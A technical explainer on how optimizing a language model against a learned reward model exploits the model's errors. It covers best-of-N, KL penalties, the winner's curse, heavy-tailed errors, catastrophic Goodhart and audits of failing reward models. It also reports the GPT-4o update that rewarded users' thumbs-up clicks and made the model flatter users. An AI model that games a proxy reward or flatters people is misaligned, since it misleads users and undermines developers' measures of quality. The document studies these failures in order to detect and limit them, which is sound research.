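# Uncertainty estimates for reward models when a policy is optimized against them

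## What is a reward model, and how does optimization break it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of large language models train reward models on human judgments, then use the scores in place of new judgments because a network can score millions of responses, far more than a team of annotators could. They use the scores to pick the best of several responses or to train a language model to produce better ones. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

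The policy is the language model being optimized, which defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before optimization. The true reward is the quality that developers want the reward model's score to track, and usually nobody observes it directly. Developers instead observe the proxy reward, which is the score itself. Early in optimization, the true and proxy rewards both tend to rise. Overoptimization begins when further optimization still raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

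Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) illustrated this in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* with Atari games, where the true reward can be read from the game score. They froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward predicted by the model kept climbing while the agent's game score collapsed.

Attaching an error estimate to every score might prevent this, because a developer could stop optimizing or discount the score wherever the estimate was large. Whether the estimates can be trusted depends on how reward models learn and how optimization changes the responses they score.

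### From preference pairs to a score

Annotators are bad at giving absolute marks and better at comparisons, so the usual training example is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To turn comparisons into a score, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

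$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. To train a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. This loss is small when the preferred response $y_w$ scores well above the rejected response $y_l$.

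This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, express this in terms of identifiability: pairwise data can determine only reward differences. Scores of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore give no information about which response is better.

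Researchers fix the free offset by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. But this sets one constant for the whole dataset and leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. Two reward models can agree on every comparison and still differ by five points on every response to some prompt, and this difference is not an error in either model. An error bar on a reward therefore has a definite meaning only after subtracting the reward of a chosen baseline response.

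### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. A developer draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This amounts to sampling from a new policy, and we can calculate how far it is from the reference policy.

A response's rank $u$ is the fraction of the reference policy's samples for the same prompt that have a lower proxy reward, so it runs from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. For a single draw from the reference policy, $u$ is uniformly distributed. The highest-ranked of $N$ draws has density $N u^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. Since the uniform density is 1, $N u^{N-1}$ is also the likelihood ratio, the probability of a response under best-of-$N$ sampling divided by its probability under the reference policy.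 For $N = 64$, the ratio is 64 at the top of the ranking and about $7 \times 10^{-18}$ at the median.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when the responses come from the new policy. Here it equals $\log N$ plus $(N-1)$ times the average of $\log u$, and that average is $-1/N$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 64$ this gives $4.16 - 0.98$, or about 3.2 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The value then grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at 1,000 draws and 10 nats at about 60,000.

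For years papers quoted the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, and that it can be far too high. If the reference policy can only answer 0 or 1, with equal probability, then best-of-N converges on the better answer and the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $N$. The derivation above doesn't cover this case because it assumed a continuous ranking, in which no single response has appreciable probability. The paper also proved that if no response has probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With $N = 64$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for paragraphs of text, but not for one-word answers.

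The size of the KL divergence depends on its direction. The figure of 3.2 nats is an average over the best-of-64 policy's responses. For the divergence averaged over the reference policy's responses, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a bound of $N - 1 - \log N$, which is about 59 nats for $N = 64$. Best-of-64 raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 64, but it almost never selects a response from the lower half of the ranking.

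Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely, in small steps. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

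Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, already used a KL constraint to stop the tuned model from drifting too far from the pretrained one. Stiennon and colleagues used one to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, which PPO only approximates. The likelihood ratio between this solution and the reference policy grows exponentially with the proxy reward, with no fixed cap like the factor of $N$ in best-of-N. With $\tau = 0.1$, overestimating a response's reward by one point multiplies its odds against another response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

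### How the true reward rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) ran one of the few studies that tracked overoptimization with human judges. They trained summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, optimizing them to varying degrees, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

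Human labels cost too much to map this curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a gold reward, a known stand-in for true reward. The gold reward was the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and measured the gold reward at every stage. The gold model is normally much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), this difference in size imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture.

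Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, with zero as the starting point, and found that two simple curves fit:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast gold reward improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the curve bends down. A little calculus shows what the shapes imply. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and takes about 7.4 times the KL of its peak to lose everything it had gained. (The second formula has infinite slope at zero, so the researchers do not trust it near the origin.)

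The researchers chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to $N = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it with a run up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$ and so tolerated more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize sooner, as gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

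More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL, so the penalty helped about as much as stopping the run early. The penalty also let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at the same KL without raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but it cites no measurement for this claim. Still, Gao and colleagues used mostly default PPO settings and warned that their finding might be sensitive to them, so it seems unwise to treat the question as settled.

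KL divergence is a poor measure of how wrong the reward model's scores have become. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and also for the same damage. A policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to reward, and a small change that exploits the reward model's errors can do a lot of harm. A limit of 10 nats that proved safe for one method is therefore little guide to what is safe for another.

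These experiments measure proxies against a gold model that is a network of the same family, so they would not reveal an error common to both. Gao and colleagues also left out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want, which they called the main limitation of their work.

Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the policy directly on the preference pairs and use the exact solution above to treat the policy's own likelihood ratios as an implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran three such methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging the summaries, and found the same hump. Runs with a loose KL limit often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. For DPO, the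 implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the policy, so a reward can do well on a fixed test set and still be a poor target for optimization.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the learned score with an exact checker, which compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the program against tests. Liu, Shi and Sun see these checkers as a complement to learned rewards. A checker works only when an output can be right or wrong, and it doesn't measure helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

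Learned reward models are used even in reasoning tasks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that use them to select among candidate solutions, to filter synthetic training data, and to supply rewards during reinforcement learning, especially where no reference answer exists or where a single judgment at the end gives too little guidance. The survey also cites work on literary translation in which an explicit reward model improved the output and DPO made it worse.

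The same survey counts language-model judges as "generative" reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. In some reasoning settings they select better answers than a scalar reward model built on the same base model, but they are slower and cost more to run. Developers also use judges in place of human annotators to produce preference labels, then train ordinary reward models on those labels. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues, the scalar models in particular still generalize poorly to unfamiliar domains, difficulty levels and formats, and their accuracy on benchmarks may not match their usefulness in best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

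Commercial systems mix several of these signals. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI wrote that it trains ChatGPT models by reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which is also a proxy reward and one that a policy can earn by being agreeable. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

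### Covariate shift and the kinds of uncertainty

Optimizing a policy against a reward model causes what statisticians call covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt together with a response. Optimization makes the policy produce some responses more often, but it doesn't change how people judge those responses.

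The reward model's average error under the optimized policy $\pi$ equals its average error under the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ when each response is weighted by the likelihood ratio $w(x,y) = \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. If the errors are large where $w$ is large, a reward model with a low average error on the reference policy's responses can have a high average error on the optimized policy's responses. Optimization makes this more likely because it raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates. In principle, one could estimate the new average by reweighting errors measured on the old responses. In practice, a test set of 10,000 old responses may contain none of the kind that the optimized policy usually writes, and reweighting can't correct for their absence.

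An estimate of error under these conditions has to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the labels. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and their labelers agreed with them on 77%. More labels would make those percentages more precise but would not raise them to 100%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more labels of the right kind could reduce it. A reward model trained without any poems in Welsh has high epistemic uncertainty about them, even if every reader would agree on which one is best.

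A single predicted probability doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. An output of 50% may mean that people are evenly split, or that the network hasn't learned which response they prefer. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, matters more for overoptimization because it concerns whether the score is wrong.

Neither kind covers every error. Rafailov and colleagues list two standard explanations for overoptimization. The policy may produce responses outside the reward model's training distribution, or the reward model may have learned a spurious correlation, such as one between length and quality. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters in the summarization project was biased toward longer summaries. When a human edit made a summary both better and shorter, the model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Such a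 bias can affect responses that are well represented in the training data, where most measures of epistemic uncertainty would be low.

### What "reliable" can mean

Someone who calls a reward model's uncertainty reliable may have any of three properties in mind.

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often annotators prefer each response. For example, of all the pairs where it gives the first response an 80% chance of being preferred, annotators should prefer that response in 80%. Calibration is easy to lose and fairly easy to restore on a fixed distribution. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on all-or-nothing labels from the gold model, which left the proxies miscalibrated, and corrected this afterwards by rescaling the scores on a validation set.

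An uncertainty estimate has good error ranking if the responses with the highest stated uncertainty have the largest errors. Only the order matters, so the estimate can be in any units. A developer who wants to discard or penalize suspicious responses needs this property most.

Coverage is the fraction of a method's intervals that contain the true reward. A method that gives each reward a 90% interval has correct coverage if 90% of those intervals contain the true reward. Conformal prediction guarantees this even if the reward model is inaccurate, provided that the calibration and test points are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution.

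An uncertainty estimate can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs, and a reward model always gives the longer response a 70% chance of being preferred. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so it can't be used to tell which 30% of its predictions are wrong. If an uncertainty estimate ranks errors perfectly, dividing it by ten keeps the ranking but makes intervals built from it far too narrow.

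Intervals can cover the true reward for most of the reference policy's responses but few of the responses that optimization selects. Suppose intervals of one fixed width contain the true reward for 90% of the reference policy's responses, and all the misses fall in the top tenth by proxy reward. The best of 64 draws by proxy reward lands in that top tenth 99.9% of the time, so the intervals contain the true reward for only about one in a thousand of the responses that best-of-64 returns.

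## Why does optimization pick out the reward model's errors?

Optimization picks responses by their proxy reward, which is the true reward plus an error. Of two equally good responses, it picks the one with the larger error, so it favors responses that the reward model overrates. By contrast, suppose the users of a chatbot start writing in Portuguese, a language that is rare in the reward model's training data. The proxy rewards will probably become less accurate, but nothing in this change favors overrated responses.

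### The winner's curse

Suppose a reward model scores 64 equally good responses to one prompt, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. Each score is unbiased, but the highest one overstates the true reward by about 2.3 standard deviations of the error, on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, say best-of-N suffers from it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, explains that the maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the expected maximum of several unbiased estimates is at least as high as the best true value.

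If the responses differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the split for systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best, and the same algebra applies to responses:

$$\text{expected overstatement} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from differences in true reward, and $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. If true reward and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then $h^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.41$. The best of 64 responses scores about 3.3 above average, but its true reward is only 1.7 above average.

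True reward still rises with $N$ in this example, but slowly, because $\kappa_N$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \log N}$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound to analyze best-of-N. At 1,000 draws, the winner's true reward is 2.3 above average. This simple form of the winner's curse therefore explains why the scores are too high, but not why true reward would fall.

The curse can occur without competing candidates. Suppose a reward model scores bad responses whose true reward is $-1$, with a normal error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only responses that score above zero are kept. The average error is zero over all the responses but about 1.5 over those kept. The same problem arises when a developer filters training data with a reward model.

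Rescoring the winner with a second model trained on separate data removes the bias if the errors are pure noise, but it can fail otherwise. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* for policies that assign treatments to people, which researchers often evaluate with a predictive model. They constructed examples in which the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on historical data, and a separate model does the evaluation, but the estimated benefit is still far too high. The cause is bias from a misspecified or regularized model, which is small on the historical data but can become large on the decisions that the new policy favors.

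They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual evaluation methods gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Likewise, a reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses can still greatly overestimate reward after optimization, even when a second model is used as a check.

### The top of the ranking decides the result

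To find out when true reward falls, we need to know how good the responses are at each proxy rank. Let $u$ again be a response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at rank $u$. Since the winner's rank has density $N u^{N-1}$, the average true reward under best-of-N is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

Khalaf and colleagues (2025) worked with this formula, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases a method for auditing reward models on it. The formula depends only on the order of the scores. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves best-of-N's selections unchanged, so recalibrating a reward model as Gao and colleagues did cannot improve them.

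At $N = 64$, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ranking with probability $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or about 47%. Suppose a defect lowers the true reward of those top responses from 0.9 to 0.4. The average over all responses drops by only 0.005, which would be hard to detect on a benchmark, but the average for best-of-64 drops by 0.24.

Khalaf and colleagues demonstrated this with 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest scores, where they made the true reward decrease as the proxy increased. True reward rose with $N$ and then collapsed. Even when the proxy was wrong only in the top 5% of scores, a softer selection rule tuned on known true rewards gained about 10% over ordinary best-of-N from around $N = 50$.

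A second formula from Gui and colleagues gives the value of one more draw. The extra response changes the outcome only if it beats the current best, and so

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

The factor $u^N(1-u)$ peaks at $u = N/(N+1)$, which is about 0.985 when $N = 64$, so whether a 65th draw helps or harms depends mostly on whether $Q$ is rising or falling near that rank. Gui and colleagues proved that $V$ cannot change direction more often than $Q$ does. If $Q$ has a single peak, a developer can stop at the first $N$ where another draw doesn't help, because no larger number of draws will do better.

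True reward under best-of-N can have more than one turning point, even when it is bounded and non-negative. For example, if $Q(u) = u - 1.78u^2 + 0.92u^3$, then $V$ rises until $N = 2$, falls until $N = 12$ and rises again. This contradicts a stronger result stated by Khalaf and colleagues, that any such reward has at most one turning point. Gui and colleagues point out that several turning points can arise in practice when a dataset mixes easy prompts, where $Q$ peaks early, with hard prompts, where it peaks late. A first dip in true reward is therefore weak evidence that all larger values of $N$ are worse.

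### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

Best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, but many evaluations pool scores from different prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge, an August 2025 version of GPT-5, scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, and the correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average.

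The judge's choices gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Most of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Those differences don't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. The pooled correlation is even less informative for reward models trained on preference pairs, because the pairs don't determine the offset shared by all of a prompt's scores.

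Ties caused part of the loss. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg had the judge compare two responses directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement on the same pairs, up from 21%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflated these figures. The experiment shows how weak the signal can be within a prompt, but it covers only one round of selection by a fixed judge, so it doesn't show how the signal changes under heavy optimization.

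### The tail of the errors

A very high score may come from a very good response whose score has a moderate error, or from a mediocre response whose score has a huge one. Which is more likely depends on the upper tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

Suppose a right answer has a true reward of 1, a wrong answer has a true reward of 0, and the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error. At a proxy score of $s$, a right answer has an error of $s - 1$ and a wrong answer has an error of $s$. Observing a score of $s$ multiplies the odds that the answer is right by $p(s-1)/p(s)$, where $p$ is the density of the errors.

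With Gaussian errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, this ratio is $e^{(2s-1)/2\sigma^2}$, which grows without limit, so an answer with a very high score is almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially at a rate of $1/b$, the ratio stays at $e^{1/b}$ for every score above 1. If half of all answers are right and $b = 1$, an answer with a very high score is right 73% of the time, and drawing more answers can't raise that probability. Heavy-tailed errors have tails that fall more slowly than any exponential, and for the usual heavy-tailed distributions the ratio returns to 1 as the score grows. For a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, a score of 100 raises the odds that an answer is right by only 4%.

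Gui and colleagues proved the general version for any bounded true reward and an error independent of it. As $N$ grows, the true reward of the response chosen by best-of-N approaches its maximum under Gaussian errors and a plateau under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average for a random response, so if any $N$ beats random selection, some finite $N$ is best. In the right-or-wrong example with half the answers right, the best $N$ is 5 when errors follow a $t$ distribution with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. If the logarithm of the error density is concave, true reward never falls with $N$, whatever the mix of good and bad responses. For any other error density, there is some two-valued reward for which $Q$ falls somewhere.

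All of this assumes that good and bad responses have the same error distribution. If they don't, even Gaussian errors can do harm, because wrong answers with a wider spread of scores will outnumber right ones at high enough scores, even if their mean is lower. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, with right answers' scores having mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores having mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. At a score of 2, right answers are about twice as common as wrong ones. At a score of 4, wrong answers are 1.7 times as common as right ones, and at 6 they are 60 times as common.

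Gui and colleagues proved that with Gaussian errors of varying size, best-of-N converges on whichever level of true reward has the largest error variance. If the worst responses have the most variable scores, it converges on the worst responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reached a similar result independently and estimated where the turn comes:

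$$N^\star = e^{(g/d)^2/2}$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and $d$ is how much larger the standard deviation is for the wrong ones. In the example above, $N^\star$ is about 7. If $g$ were 2 instead of 1, $N^\star$ would be about 3,000. The formula gives roughly the point where the best wrong answer scores as high as the best correct one, so the true optimum may differ somewhat.

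Gui and colleagues tested their theory in 162 synthetic settings, which combined three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between proxy and true reward. In each setting they drew 20,000 sets of up to 512 responses. For the true-reward distribution that best matched the theory's assumptions, Gaussian errors never produced a decline, and errors from $t$ distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced one at every correlation. A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from $N = 12$ at a correlation of 0.5 to $N = 32$ at 0.95.

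A separate set of simulations used errors that were largest for bad responses. Performance then declined in four of the six settings, and in the worst of them best-of-N ended below random selection. In one of the four, the proxy ordered about 83% of pairs correctly (a rank accuracy of 0.828). These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they can't show which kind of error real reward models make.

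### Failures in real reward models

Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, to generate 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Four reward models scored the answers. When they received both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in correctness up to $N = 256$.

The researchers then gave the reward models the answers alone. For one model, Tulu-3 8B, correctness now peaked at $N = 4$ and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at $N = 256$ (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The answers in its top 1% were right 3.1 points less often than the average answer. A further test suggests that the missing question was not the cause. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, the top 1% was again better than average and there was no longer a supported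 decline. The failure may have come from the unfamiliar format of the answer-only condition, in which the answer was moved into the user's message.

The second set came from PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four 2024 language models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on its five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming), which gave 65 combinations. For each combination, they calculated a tail statistic, the average correctness of the four top-scoring responses minus the average of all 32. A negative value means that a response picked at random from the top four is less likely to be correct than one picked at random from all 32.

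Six of the 65 values were negative, all on the programming benchmark, MBPP+. Correctness with the Eurus-7B reward model peaked at $N = 2$ and then fell by 5.9 points. With three others, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, any selection lowered correctness, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than a random response. The wrong programs with top scores tended to be longer than other wrong programs, and were more likely to parse and to include documentation.

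The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail statistic was +13.0 points on responses from Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on those from Claude 3 Haiku. An audit on one policy's responses may therefore be of little use for predicting failures on another's.

Failures were rare in these pools, but 32 draws is a small budget. Yano and colleagues used six newer reward models, most from 2025, to score a dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. According to their analysis, this combination makes accuracy rise at first and eventually fall as the number of draws grows. Some of their measured curves did fall, so it is doubtful that the low failure rate at 32 draws would hold at several thousand.

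### Choosing a budget cap

Gui and colleagues used the tail statistic to limit $N$. They split the prompts in half. If the tail statistic was negative on the first half, they chose the $N$ that gave the highest correctness there, and otherwise they left it at 32. They measured the effect on the second half, then swapped the halves and repeated. This cross-fitting keeps the winner's curse out of the estimate because each cap is tested on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

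Compared with best-of-32, the cap raised correctness by 9.2 points on average in the six combinations with negative tails and by 0.85 points across all 65. Soft best-of-N, which chooses at random but favors higher-ranked responses, did almost as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.68 points. The cap also saves computation, since the developer generates fewer responses.

The tail statistic also predicted well where a cap would help. Given one case where a cap helped and one where it didn't, the statistic indicated more risk in the first 98.3% of the time. Ordinary rank accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. All six failing reward models had rank accuracies between 0.39 and 0.54 on the programming task, so a conventional test on that task would have identified them. In theory, a reward model can have good average accuracy and a bad tail, but the PPE data contain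 no clear case of one.

The tail statistic needs correctness labels. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) avoids them by using only the distribution of proxy rewards for each prompt. It selects aggressively when few responses score near the maximum and cautiously when many do, and it outperformed fixed rules across several tasks. But the distribution of scores alone can't show whether the high scores belong to good or bad responses. In the PPE data, a simple measure of the spread among top scores predicted the benefit of a cap worse than chance. Gui and colleagues could not test Best-of-Tails itself because their data lacked the normalized scores it requires.

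Yano and colleagues also use no labels. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stop sampling once the number of samples passes the estimated $N^\star$. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model that failed most often, this improved accuracy in the cases where best-of-N accuracy declined. The method depends on correct answers scoring higher on average. On MBPP+, several of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested ranked wrong programs above correct ones more often than not, so the method would probably mislabel the two groups there.

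### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually limits optimization with a KL penalty instead of a number of draws. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, policies within any KL limit above zero, however small, can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward.

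The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of responses with a proxy reward above some large value $t$ to $c/t$. This raises the average proxy reward by about $c$ or more, since each of these responses has a reward of at least $t$. The KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability has grown. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases.

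For example, suppose a proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. With $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the new policy gives an extreme response once in 1,000 times. Its average proxy reward rises by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats from the original policy. If the proxy reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise its average by at most 0.2. When the error makes the tail heavy, the extreme responses need not be any better than the rest, and the other 999 in 1,000 are as good as before. True reward then stays where it started while proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

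The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that PPO would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence. They also proved a favorable result for errors that are independent of true reward and have tails lighter than any exponential. If true reward has no upper limit, selecting responses above an ever higher proxy threshold also raises their true reward without limit.

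To see which case applied, they examined two reward models of the time: Starling-7B, which also appears in the PPE tests, and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling-7B also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but the evidence was ambiguous for Starling-7B on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a policy produced the best sequence they found in 1% of its outputs, its average score would rise by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. They had no measurements of true reward, so they inferred that the errors were light-tailed because the scores were.

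Despite Starling-7B's light tails, best-of-32 with this reward model was 16.5 points worse than random selection on programming in the PPE data. The favorable theorem for light tails does not apply here because it requires errors to be independent of true reward, and polished wrong programs evidently received larger errors than correct ones. Kwa and colleagues suspected that such dependence explains the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

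They illustrate the problem with a true reward that follows a standard normal distribution and a proxy that has errors only for middling responses, those with true reward between −1 and 1. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero at every level of true reward, and their standard deviation is larger than that of true reward. Under strong selection on the proxy, nearly all the selected responses are middling, so true reward stops improving at one standard deviation above average, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. (The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because responses at the top of the middling range need the smallest error to reach a given score.)

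### Why a finite sample cannot certify larger budgets

Suppose one response in a million has a defect that earns it the highest proxy rewards. In a test with 1,000 draws per prompt, best-of-N returns such a response about 0.1% of the time. With a million draws, it does so about 63% of the time, which a developer would be unlikely to foresee from the first test.

Gui and colleagues showed that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking, their best-of-$N$ results differ by at most $N\delta$ times the range of true reward. So for any curve of true reward measured up to some $N$, another curve can match it arbitrarily closely over that range and still fall back later to the average of a random response. Mixing a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into otherwise Gaussian ones is enough to cause this later fall, and halving the share only doubles the $N$ at which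 it appears. In their synthetic grid, for example, true reward was still rising at $N = 512$ when the errors followed a $t$ distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

Testing more prompts makes the measured part of $Q$ more precise but does not solve this problem. With 32 responses per prompt, the highest point on the curve is still an average over roughly the top 1/32 of the ranking. Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of responses in the pool.

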